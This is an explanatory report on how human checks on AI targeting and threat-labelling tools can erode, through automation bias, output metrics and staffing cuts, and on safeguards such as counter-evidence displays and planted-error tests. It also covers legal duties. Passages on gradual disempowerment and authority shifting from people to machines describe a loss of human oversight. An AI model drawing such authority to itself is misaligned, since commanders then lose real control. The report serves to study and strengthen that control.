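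Decision-support systems create new ways for this kind of drift to occur. A ship's crew might stop confirming labels because they believe headquarters tests the tool thoroughly. Headquarters, meanwhile, might assume that every label the crew accepted was correct and use those cases as its test data, so the tool would appear accurate even though nobody had checked its labels.

Both studies began with a disaster, so they can't show how often shortcuts lead to one. Some shortcuts are harmless, and some improve on a bad rule. Neither case involved AI, but the process requires only a rule that takes effort to follow and a long period in which breaking it does no visible harm.

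### Counting output and blaming refusal

What an organisation measures can speed up this decline. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces later used against Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. This is a good way to stop developers from building something nobody needs. But when a reviewer approves files faster, measured efficiency rises immediately, while a wrong approval affects the figures only if someone discovers it.

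Volume is also the easiest result to announce. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* begins with the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran and calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If superiors come to expect such numbers, a reviewer who takes as long as she used to will seem slow.

The fear of blame that Amoroso and colleagues describe can have a similar effect. Suppose an officer expects three times as much blame for a wrong refusal as for a wrong approval. To minimise expected blame, she should refuse only when she thinks the recommendation is more than 75% likely to be wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. She would therefore approve recommendations that she thought were 50% to 75% likely to be wrong, and these approvals would look like ordinary agreement in the log.

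There is little evidence that this happens to naval officers. The argument rests on incentives, not on records of what happened to people who refused. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. He was right, but he had departed from procedure, and they ask whether military AI systems would permit such disobedience. An officer today may not even know what standard applies to her. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify one for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation written by AI. Without a standard, following the recommendation may seem easier to defend than rejecting it.

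### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Staff cuts can remove the independent check on the software. For example, a headquarters might have a second team examine images of each proposed target without seeing the software's answer. Out of 500 recommendations a month, the team disagrees with ten and is right about six. An official looking for savings sees that 98% of the team's answers match the software's and disbands the team. The next month's records contain no disagreements and no discovered errors, so the software appears to have improved, even though it still makes the six mistakes and the people who would have found them are gone.

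The Pentagon made one check smaller when it cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, although nobody knows whether a full team would have caught the error at Minab. Probasco provides the best-known staffing figures for AI-assisted targeting. Using Maven, a cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps showed that it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

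The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a lot of labour. Before Maven, soldiers collected data, requested permission and matched weapons to targets by hand, and they could make a mistake each time they passed information on. Involving fewer people may therefore have reduced errors. But the comparison doesn't show that 1,980 people had been checking targets, or that nobody did their work elsewhere. At least 21 private companies helped develop Maven, for instance, and the 20 soldiers depended on what those companies built.

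The comparison is also between exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and a war, in which the 2003 cell dealt with an enemy who was trying to hide. Probasco's study is about how the Army developed the software, and draws on interviews and observation of one exercise. The staffing comparison doesn't include the share of targets that each cell identified wrongly, or how many mistakes its members caught. The newer cell could have matched the 2003 cell's speed with a hundredth of the staff while checking its work better, worse or not at all.

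The newsletter article *Maven* gives a rare accuracy figure. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the same corps. The tests probably involved an earlier version of Maven, and recognising an object is only part of choosing a target. The figures also don't measure how well analysts did with Maven's help, which is needed to judge the smaller cell.

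Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to examine every case, each pair would have 36 seconds. The second person would be an obvious one to remove, particularly if both used the same software output and so tended to make the same errors.

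### Why the records look the same

Control can decline unnoticed because a ship's log may record an officer's approval without recording how she reached it. For example, an officer might question the lookout, compare two sensor reports and consider a radio call before approving an intercept. A year later, she might approve another under the same rule and on the same form after only reading the AI's label and agreeing with it. The two log entries would be identical unless the system recorded what she opened and whom she asked. Recording how long she took would help a little, but a short review can also mean an easy case.

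The outcome often doesn't reveal the mistake either. If the other ship turns away, the intercept may have deterred an attacker or frightened a fishing boat. If the commander refuses to intercept and nothing happens, the label may have been wrong, or a hostile captain may have decided to wait. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, notes that people may still dispute an assessment of an enemy's intent after the event. Similarly, a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

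The strike on the school at Minab was unusual because its victims and the building's markings made the error hard to dispute. If the missiles had hit a disused warehouse that the database listed as a command post, the record would probably have shown a successful strike. Investigators tend to examine the errors that cause an outcry, so the errors they study are unrepresentative of those that people approve.

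### Two hundred approvals and no refusals

A long run of approvals can still be evidence that an officer is missing errors. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong and errors are independent. Then 200 recommendations would contain four errors on average, and the chance that they contain none is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. An officer who approved all 200 has therefore almost certainly missed at least one error.

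This inference depends heavily on the error rate.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Chance of no error in 200 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 82% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, an officer who examined every case carefully would probably have had nothing to refuse. The chance of seeing no errors also depends on whether the errors are independent. If the recommendations came in 20 batches of ten, each based on one intelligence file and either all right or all wrong, the chance of no error would be about 67% even if each batch had a 2% chance of being wrong.

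A record with no overrides is also weak evidence of how much an officer still checks. At the 2% error rate, an officer who catches half of all errors and never overrules a correct recommendation has a 13% chance of accepting all 200. An officer who catches a quarter has a 37% chance. An inspector could distinguish an officer who catches every error from one who catches none, but would need a much longer record to identify a partial decline.

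Wartime data seldom reveal the error rate. Investigators would need to establish the truth in about 750 randomly chosen cases to estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. They often can't visit the site, and a captured or sunken ship is easier to identify than one that sailed away. Peacetime tests can measure an error rate, but that rate will change when an enemy disguises ships or jams sensors.

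### From centaur to minotaur

Oktenli argues in *Military AI* that the decline in human control is a transfer of authority, and that treating it only as a fault in human psychology hides the transfer. An officer who can't interpret a confidence score defers to it, and the record lists the decision as hers. When many people do this, consequential decisions move to machines "one deferral at a time", although no policy assigned them there.

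In a 2026 working paper, Oktenli, an independent researcher on authority in human-machine systems, described the two ends of this movement as a "centaur" command structure, in which a person leads and AI assists, and a "minotaur" structure, in which AI leads and the person becomes a figurehead who approves its choices. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he adds that slow review can also remove authority. If a system acts by default and finishes before the person supervising it can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The article is mainly about autonomous systems, but a decision-support system would come close to the same problem if its recommendations took effect whenever nobody objected in time.

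The account explains well how a service could end up with an arrangement that nobody chose, but it too readily treats deference as a loss of authority. A captain who accepts the ship's position from her navigator without recalculating it remains in command, because she knows how he works and can ask him to show her the chart. When she defers to software, she loses authority if she has no comparable way to question it or has stopped using the one she has.

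There is also little evidence that deference grows over time. The experiments on students, cadets and members of the public show that people follow wrong advice, but most measured this in a single session. The cadets who worked with an assistant for three months faced the test dilemma only at the end, so the study can't show whether they had become more compliant. INSS expects people to question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. This is plausible, but measuring it would require testing the same people repeatedly.

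Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that incentives to adopt AI could slowly reduce human influence, even though each adoption looks sensible. They called this gradual disempowerment. Fujimoto and Benz draw on the idea to make a broader claim about military AI. In an arms race, they argue, commanders will conclude that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than people, and may think it irresponsible not to use it. As AI takes over more work, operations become too complex for people to oversee. Fujimoto and Benz warn that people might not notice the change until they had already ceded authority.

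They acknowledge that military research still lacks a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and suggest that long-term studies might detect it. Without a definition and a measure, the theory is hard to refute, since its supporters could treat a lack of visible decline as a sign that it is well hidden. Military Strategy Magazine likewise calls the effect of language-based AI on human thinking and decisions "unexplored".

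The idea that a military unit using AI for months catches a falling share of the AI's errors is still a theory, assembled from narrower observations by researchers and investigators. Experiments show that people rely too much on automated advice. Studies of the Challenger and Black Hawk disasters trace how practice departed from its original standards over years. In the Maven project, a much smaller staff worked at the speed of a large one.

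### Is the software simply better?

Officers may also override a system less often because it has improved. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle for the aircraft, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but to monitor the launch closely.

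The history of Maven offers some support for this explanation. Lawfare recounts that special operators in Somalia found an early version useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. They seem to have used the software more as it became more useful, and an observer who counted only how often they relied on it would have mistaken this for a loss of control.

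The catapult launch is a favourable case for trusting a computer, though, because the task barely changes from one launch to the next and everyone on deck sees within seconds whether the aircraft is flying. Engineers can therefore show that the computer is reliable enough for the pilot to trust. A commander who accepts a threat label gets much less feedback on whether it was correct. Kahn also warns of automation bias.

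The override rate can fall because the tool has improved or because officers' checks have weakened, and the rate alone doesn't show which. In the table, officers first refuse 8 of every 100 recommendations, then 2 of every 100 a year later. The table gives three possible reasons for the fall and assumes that officers never refuse a correct recommendation.

| Per 100 recommendations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Refused | Wrong but approved |
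|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Better software, same checking | 2.5 | 80% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Same software, weaker checking | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Better software, weaker checking | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The number of wrong approvals falls to a quarter of its original level in the second row and quadruples in the third. In the last row it doesn't change, because the officers check less and this cancels out the software's gain in accuracy. This may be the most likely result, since better software gives people a reason to check less. A navy might accept it for routine contacts, but the money it spent on safer software would not have made it any safer.

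To tell these cases apart, the navy needs to know how many errors officers catch as well as how many recommendations they refuse. It could measure this by placing known errors among the recommendations they review, or by having a separate team investigate a random sample of approvals. The team should find fewer wrong recommendations before officers see them if the software has improved, and more among those officers approved if they have stopped checking.

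Justified trust should also vary with conditions. If developers make a tool more accurate in clear weather but not in haze, officers who understand it should override it less often on clear days and about as often as before on hazy ones. If overrides fell equally in both conditions, that would suggest the officers were following habit. Overrides should also rise when a sudden fault makes the software worse. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed its algorithms performing less well as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them. Those soldiers were still comparing the output with something they could see for themselves.

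## Which safeguards keep the human check effective?

An officer is more likely to correct a wrong threat assessment if her display, team or routine gives her a reason to doubt it. The US Navy began a long search for such safeguards after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. Its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme studied how experienced crews make decisions and built an experimental display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

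### A display with the case against

In simulated missions near a coast, officers made much the same mistakes as the crew of the Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes officers who confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment regardless of later information.

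The designers therefore tried to reduce how much the officers had to remember. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time and replayed this history whenever an officer selected the track. Another had an arrow showing whether altitude was rising or falling, which Admiral Crowe had wanted in 1988. A third showed the crew's planned responses as bars, each covering the period in which that response would still work.

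The "basis for assessment" panel mattered most for a wrong label. It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept it. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, she might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and she could then send a friendly aircraft to look. For Flight 655, the panel might have listed the radio silence and the shared airfield as evidence of a threat, and the steady climb, the civilian code and the air corridor as evidence against one. It might also have included the assumption that the brief military reply came from this aircraft. An officer who saw that assumption in writing would have had a reason to ask when the reply had last appeared.

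*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, distinguishes a "status" display, which gives officers the reasons for an assessment, from a "command" display, which tells them what to do without giving the reasons.

Eight teams of expert officers tried the display in a simulator, each working through two scenarios with it and two without. At the early and middle checks, but not the late one, teams using the display identified significantly more of the contacts that a separate group of experts considered critical. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged fewer spoken reports of sensor data. They didn't warn more contacts or aim radar at more of them, so the display doesn't seem to have made them more aggressive.

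This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants did the job professionally. But only eight teams took part, they used an earlier version of the display, and the researchers couldn't test the panels separately. The officers spent most of their time on the track data, the history and the planned responses. They rated the list of evidence as a substantial help when they had time to read it and the data conflicted. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often officers corrected a wrong assessment, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the display aids awareness than that it guards against deference.

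A list of counter-evidence may also fail because officers explain it away. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher) reports that experienced air-defence personnel formed an idea of what an aircraft was and then fitted conflicting data into it. The researchers saw no sign that anyone changed their mind. Officers had complained that the display's method of rating threats was too simple, so the researchers wrote a new one based on how officers judge threats. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of 17 experienced participants (r = 0.71, where 1 would be perfect). Officers may accept such a tool more easily, but it may repeat their mistakes, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right.

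### Evidence from outside the software

Officers who tried early versions of the TADMUS display wanted to see raw data before deciding to engage, and the designers made it available for any contact. How much this helps depends on what counts as raw data. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, an officer moves the cursor over an entry and reads that the emitter is "verified as Cyrano IV", a radar associated with the F-1 aircraft. The officer doesn't need to call the electronic warfare operator, but the entry gives someone's conclusion without the data behind it. The operator might have added that the signal was faint. Fewer spoken reports probably help in a busy operations room, but some of those reports include doubts that a display leaves out.

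A commander can't interpret a learned model's raw inputs in ninety seconds. A short list of the separate reports behind a track would be more useful, with the source, age and sensor condition for each. On the Gettysburg, a note that the IFF equipment was faulty would have shown the crew that a missing reply meant less than usual. Each extra line takes time to read, so the display should put reports that conflict with the label at the top.

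A second team with its own sources is a stronger check, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose software labels 1,000 ships in a month and gets 20 wrong. A team working from cameras, lookouts and radio calls might dispute 14 of those 20 labels and mistakenly dispute 29 of the 980 correct ones. Examining all 1,000 ships at three minutes each takes 50 hours, and settling the 43 disputes at ten minutes each takes about another seven. A destroyer with tired watchkeepers could do this only for contacts that might lead to an irreversible step.

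Another ship's crew can sometimes provide the second judgement, as the crew of the Sides could have done in 1988. But ships share tracks by data link, and a label sent with a track can lead the second crew into the same error. The first crew should therefore ask what the other ship's own sensors show before sending the label.

### Thinking before reading the advice

An easier way to get a partly independent judgement is to have the officer record hers before the label appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

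Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to request the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that prompted thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
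| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs undid some of the harm from wrong advice, but less than half. They did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more on average.

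Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because people who think for themselves also reject some good advice. Judging from the totals, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67% if the design made them think first. This five-point loss may be due to chance. If it is real, the value of making people think first depends on how often the tool is wrong. With a tool that errs in 20 of 1,000 cases, the same rates would produce about 4 more correct answers among those 20 and 49 fewer among the other 980. The method would then make sense only where following wrong advice does at least 13 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which is easily true of a missile launch but not of a routine radio call.

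Newer studies help explain the effect of recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 people disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). This held after controlling for whether the AI was right, so confidence probably makes officers less likely to accept good advice as well as bad. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave their own earlier assessment slightly more weight than the AI's. Under time pressure, however, they moved closer to the AI, so the method may work less well in an operations room.

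An officer's honest first judgement is often "unknown", and the presence of AI may discourage her from recording it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without access to an AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. People who could consult one almost never declined, and in a later experiment paying people for accuracy did not significantly change this. The form should therefore offer "unknown" as an ordinary answer, and the officer should complete it before the advice becomes available. This may not be enough, because just having the option to ask the AI made people less willing to decline.

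### What would change your mind?

The display could also prompt an officer to state what observation would change her assessment. A good answer names something that would distinguish one kind of ship from another and that somebody can look for immediately. Suppose a lookout would see nets beside half of the fishing boats that move like the unidentified ship, but beside only 2% of attackers. Seeing nets is then 25 times as likely if the ship is a fishing boat as it is if the ship is an attacker. Seeing no nets only about doubles the odds of an attacker, because half of the fishing boats wouldn't show any either.

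The evidence for such prompts comes from other fields. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, but an officer who sees one for every contact will probably start to type the same answer each time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too many interruptions can increase mental workload and lower performance. A navy could limit the prompt to contacts where the sensors disagree or where a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

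Minimum review times need similar limits. Under such a rule, the system refuses an approval until a set period has passed. Buçinca's 30-second wait had some success, but a reviewer can spend the wait looking at something else. The rule may do more to restrain her superiors. If every target file needs at least four minutes, a superior who wants more files approved has to find more reviewers or openly change the rule. *Educating Naval Leaders for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Portuguese Naval Academy paper by Soares, Martins and colleagues, calls for comparable "speed bumps" in routine planning but would keep instant execution for genuine emergencies, which is a sensible limit.

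### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Explanations and confidence scores, which developers often propose as the remedy for blind trust, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in a 2024 meta-analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

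Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, drawing on 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

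Higher accuracy with a tool than without it also doesn't show that people catch the tool's errors. Suppose officers are right 70% of the time and a tool 90%. If the tool's explanations lead them to accept every answer, their accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but they catch none of its mistakes. To find out whether explanations help officers catch errors, a navy has to look separately at the cases in which the tool is wrong.

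The 2024 review suggests that people improve on an AI's results when they are good at the task themselves. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people managed only 55%, and together they scored 69%, below the AI alone. People who are good at a task may be better at knowing when to overrule the AI, which is a reason to keep officers in practice. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. On a ship, software could maintain the tracks while sailors identified the doubtful ones by eye.

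Confidence scores might be more useful in another form. The air-defence officers Liebhaber and Feher consulted distrusted numerical threat ratings because a number implies more precision than the judgement has. They preferred a graphic, or the words "high", "medium" and "low". Words remove the false precision, but "high" could mean 60% to one officer and 95% to another. A count would be clearer, such as "14 of the last 200 ships with this rating in these waters proved hostile". A navy can display such a count only if it finds out whether those ships were hostile.

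### Options without a ranking

Software can also influence the choice of response. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that AI should always present more than one option, because a single recommendation becomes "the voice of authority". They also want it to remind troops of the rules of engagement and to report observations in neutral terms, for example that a car appears to be civilian and isn't carrying a heavy load. They haven't tested the proposal. One of their main examples is also doubtful, because they blame the Vincennes shootdown on a misidentification by Aegis, but the crew had supplied that identification.

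An unranked list of options would help a commander who has no worked-out alternative to an intercept. People may still read the first option as the recommendation, but the display could avoid this by sorting the options by a stated, relevant criterion, such as how long each will remain available. If the tool ranks well, removing the ranking makes the commander spend time on comparisons the tool has already made. If the tool wrongly labels a ship hostile, five options for dealing with a hostile ship will all share the mistake, so at least one option should suit a harmless vessel.

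### Training and planted errors

Training alone is a weak safeguard. In the old flight simulator experiment, it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes plans to study training and the display together in the last phase of the TADMUS programme, which makes sense because a new display changes what a crew needs to practise.

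Soares and colleagues propose exercises in which an algorithm recommends a flawed or unethical plan and instructors reward students who challenge it, but they report no results. If the algorithm is always wrong, students will learn to reject it automatically, so instructors should include good recommendations too and mark students down for rejecting them needlessly.

Soares and colleagues also want regular drills without the digital systems, although these would take hours from crews that have few to spare. The drills would slow the loss of skill and prepare crews for a tool failing in the middle of a fight, which worries Babick. French and Lindsay recount a precedent in which the US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its requirements, then restored it after the fleet reported that the skill was a useful backup and helped sailors notice when their satellite navigation was wrong.

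A navy can check whether training or any other safeguard works with seeded tests, in which testers place known errors among the cases an officer reviews and count how many she catches. If she catches 8 of 20, her catch rate is 40%. Luck strongly affects a sample this small, and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so a true rate anywhere in that range could reasonably have produced the result. If she caught 80 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%. Testers can reach 200 errors sooner by pooling results from ten officers, but the average may hide one who catches almost nothing. They also need to count the correct cases that an officer rejects.

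The catch rate makes the override rate easier to interpret. Suppose officers catch 40% of the planted errors and correct 12 real ones in a month. There were probably about 30 real errors (12 ÷ 0.4), of which about 18 got through. If the 40% comes from only 20 planted errors, the number that got through could be from about 7 to 51. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting only obvious mistakes would make the crew look more vigilant than it is, so testers should include merged tracks and missing contacts as well as wrong labels.

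Planting false contacts in a ship's systems during live operations is dangerous. The crew might change course or fire because of something that isn't there, and the false track could spread to other ships by data link. Crews would also learn to suspect a test. If testers planted 20 hostile-looking contacts for every real attacker, a crew that dismissed every contact would be right 20 times out of 21 and might lose the ship the other time. Hiding a real contact to test for omissions would be worse. In a headquarters, a planted target file that nobody removed could lead to a strike on a real building.

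Exercises, simulators and recordings of past watches avoid these dangers. Officers may pay more attention when they know they are in an exercise, so they probably catch a larger share of errors there than at sea. For real operations, a separate team can review a random sample of approvals afterwards, without putting false information on anyone's screen.

### When nobody can review each missile

These checks take too long for the last seconds of a missile attack, so the commander has to exercise control beforehand, through the conditions in the Aegis doctrine statements and the decision to let the system fire by itself.

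A commander can set many of the limits on automatic fire in advance. She can confine it to fast, low, closing tracks in one sector, exclude the route her own aircraft use to return, and set a time when the permission ends. She can also order the crew to go back to requiring human approval before firing if a sensor that a condition depends on, such as the IFF equipment, fails. Her staff can test the conditions on recorded traffic and look for tracks that meet them but shouldn't be fired on.

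Such tests cannot rule out rare errors. If the staff replay 10,000 recorded civilian and friendly tracks and none matches the rule, the true rate of wrong matches could still be about 3 in 10,000. (With no matches in n cases, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.) If 200 such aircraft pass each day, that allows up to six wrong matches in 100 days of continuous automatic fire, but only about 0.04 if the crew uses automatic fire for ten minutes a day. Restricting when the crew uses automatic fire can therefore protect other aircraft more than refining the rule further.

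A commander who approves a description in advance can't judge the particular object that later fits it. An airliner in trouble might fit it by flying low with a dead transponder, while an attacker who has guessed the conditions might stay just outside them. The same description can also become unsafe later, if an airline opens a new route or if faulty equipment makes "no friendly reply" much weaker evidence of a threat. A supervisor who can stop the launch might catch one of these cases, but only if something on the display looks wrong within a few seconds. The crew should therefore review the conditions whenever the ship moves to a new region or the traffic, the threat or the state of the sensors changes.

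### The same ninety seconds

The destroyer's commander has more time than she would have against a missile, enough to use some of these safeguards if her crew prepares. Before the patrol, the people who tested the tool told her that it does badly with fishing boats. Her crew has practised with planted errors, and her lookout has a camera he controls independently of the software. The timings below are invented, and a crew would have to rehearse and correct them.

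| Seconds | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | The display shows the track without its label. The tactical action officer records "unknown". The lookout and the electronic warfare supervisor begin to report what they observe. |
| 15–35 | The label and score appear, with the evidence for and against, the assumptions and the state of each sensor. The commander sees that one sensor dropped out ten minutes ago. |
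| 35–55 | She asks what would change the assessment. Her officer suggests nets in the water, and the lookout checks. |
| 55–80 | She compares a radio call, a slower approach, holding course and the intercept, which the display sorts by how long each remains possible. |
| 80–90 | She gives the order. |

Nobody tells the lookout that the software has rated the ship hostile, so his report stays independent. If he sees nets, the commander can revise the score. If 94 really meant a 94% chance that the ship is hostile, the sighting cuts that chance to about 39%. If the training data contained far too many hostile ships and 94 really meant 7%, the chance falls below 1%. A 39% chance is still too high to ignore, so she keeps her distance, readies her defences and makes the radio call. At ninety seconds she loses the option to intercept, but she still has the other three.

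The plan leaves the commander without the label for 15 seconds and occupies three people who have other work. If the other ship fires, she abandons the plan and follows the rules for missile defence. In heavy rain at night, the lookout may see nothing, which is no evidence either way. The commander then depends on the software and whatever the electronic warfare supervisor can hear. She should have it logged that nobody confirmed the label, and choose a response she can reverse.

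## What do law and military policy require, and who answers for a mistake?

Nobody will investigate if the destroyer's commander radios a ship that turns out to be harmless, but if she fires on a fishing boat because software labelled it hostile, investigators will ask which precautions she took and who else helped to cause the mistake. The law of war has no special rules for software that advises people, so the investigators would have to apply duties that states wrote with human lookouts and analysts in mind.

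### What the law asks of a commander at sea

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, anyone who plans or decides on an attack has three main duties. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include verifying the target, choosing weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

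The thoroughness of the precautions required depends on where the target is. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which the Red Cross commentary on the protocol describes as slightly less demanding. The rules for land also cover a missile fired from a ship at a building ashore. The stricter duty therefore applies to the Tomahawks that hit the school at Minab, but as customary law, because neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol.

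The San Remo Manual narrows this gap, though it isn't a treaty. It is a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers. Under the manual, commanders at sea should take all feasible measures to find out whether the area contains anything that is not a military objective. The manual also exempts some vessels from attack, including hospital ships and small coastal fishing boats. If a commander doubts whether an exempt vessel is helping the enemy's war effort, she must presume that it isn't. A false "hostile" label on a fishing boat can therefore keep her from realizing what the boat is and that the law protects it.

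Most of these duties apply to attacks, meaning acts of violence, and an intercept isn't one. When the destroyer turns towards the unidentified ship, the main constraints are the rules for avoiding collisions and the navy's own rules of engagement. If there is no armed conflict, any shot has to be justified as self-defence. So the law is strictest when the destroyer fires, but by then the commander may already have closed the distance because of the label and made the other captain nervous.

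### When is it reasonable to rely on the software?

After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. Lawyers cite the case for the principle that a court should judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time.

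That information includes more than what is on the screen. If a lookout could have reported in ten or twenty seconds whether the boat had nets out, and the commander had time to ask but didn't, she can't easily claim that the software misled her. Her reliance on the label would be much easier to defend if nobody could see the boat, the navy had tested the tool in similar waters, and she knew of nothing that contradicted the label. No particular score satisfies the law, since a ship with a displayed score of 94 can have a 7% chance of being hostile. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and a label whose basis the commander doesn't know is weak evidence against that presumption.

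Under the same standard, an organisation can unfairly escape blame. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a reviewer given two minutes per target can truthfully say she had no time to look at recent imagery. The superior who set that limit can't use the same excuse, and Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue in their 2025 article on the joint targeting cycle that AI already takes part in choosing targets. If they are right, the duty to verify should apply to the staff who accept its nominations and the officers who set the pace.

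Proportionality leaves even less room for relying on software, because it requires a person to weigh two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage. Experts in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) hold that people should never hand over the judgement of how much civilian harm is acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued in consultations on autonomous weapons that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, and that settings made in advance lose value as they age. Applied strictly, this would rule out much of what Aegis crews do against missiles. A workable version would require the commander to review the current air traffic just before she switches the system to automatic.

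### The American directive stops at the weapon

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The level can vary with the weapon and the mission. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised defences that protect a crewed ship against missiles don't need this approval.

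Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) still relies on the January 2023 version, which suggests that no revision had replaced it by then. The 2023 version uses "operator" where the 2012 version used "human operator". Sari points out that it defines an operator as a person, so the judgement it reserves to the operator is still human.

The directive covers advisory systems only if they are part of a weapon system. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank them, so threat-ranking software built into a destroyer's combat system would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and display. The same software in a headquarters ashore would not, even though an error in it could lead an admiral to send ten ships towards the wrong vessel.

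Outside the directive, little American law limits where forces can use AI in targeting. Lyngaas reports that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences, but sets no explicit limits on AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for contracts that let the department put a supplier's AI to "any lawful use". Such contracts therefore set few limits on uses that the law barely restricts. Anthropic refused to accept this term, which led to a legal battle with the Pentagon.

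Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. His statement may well be accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the person deciding had 20 seconds and saw only the software's summary.

### Britain, NATO and China

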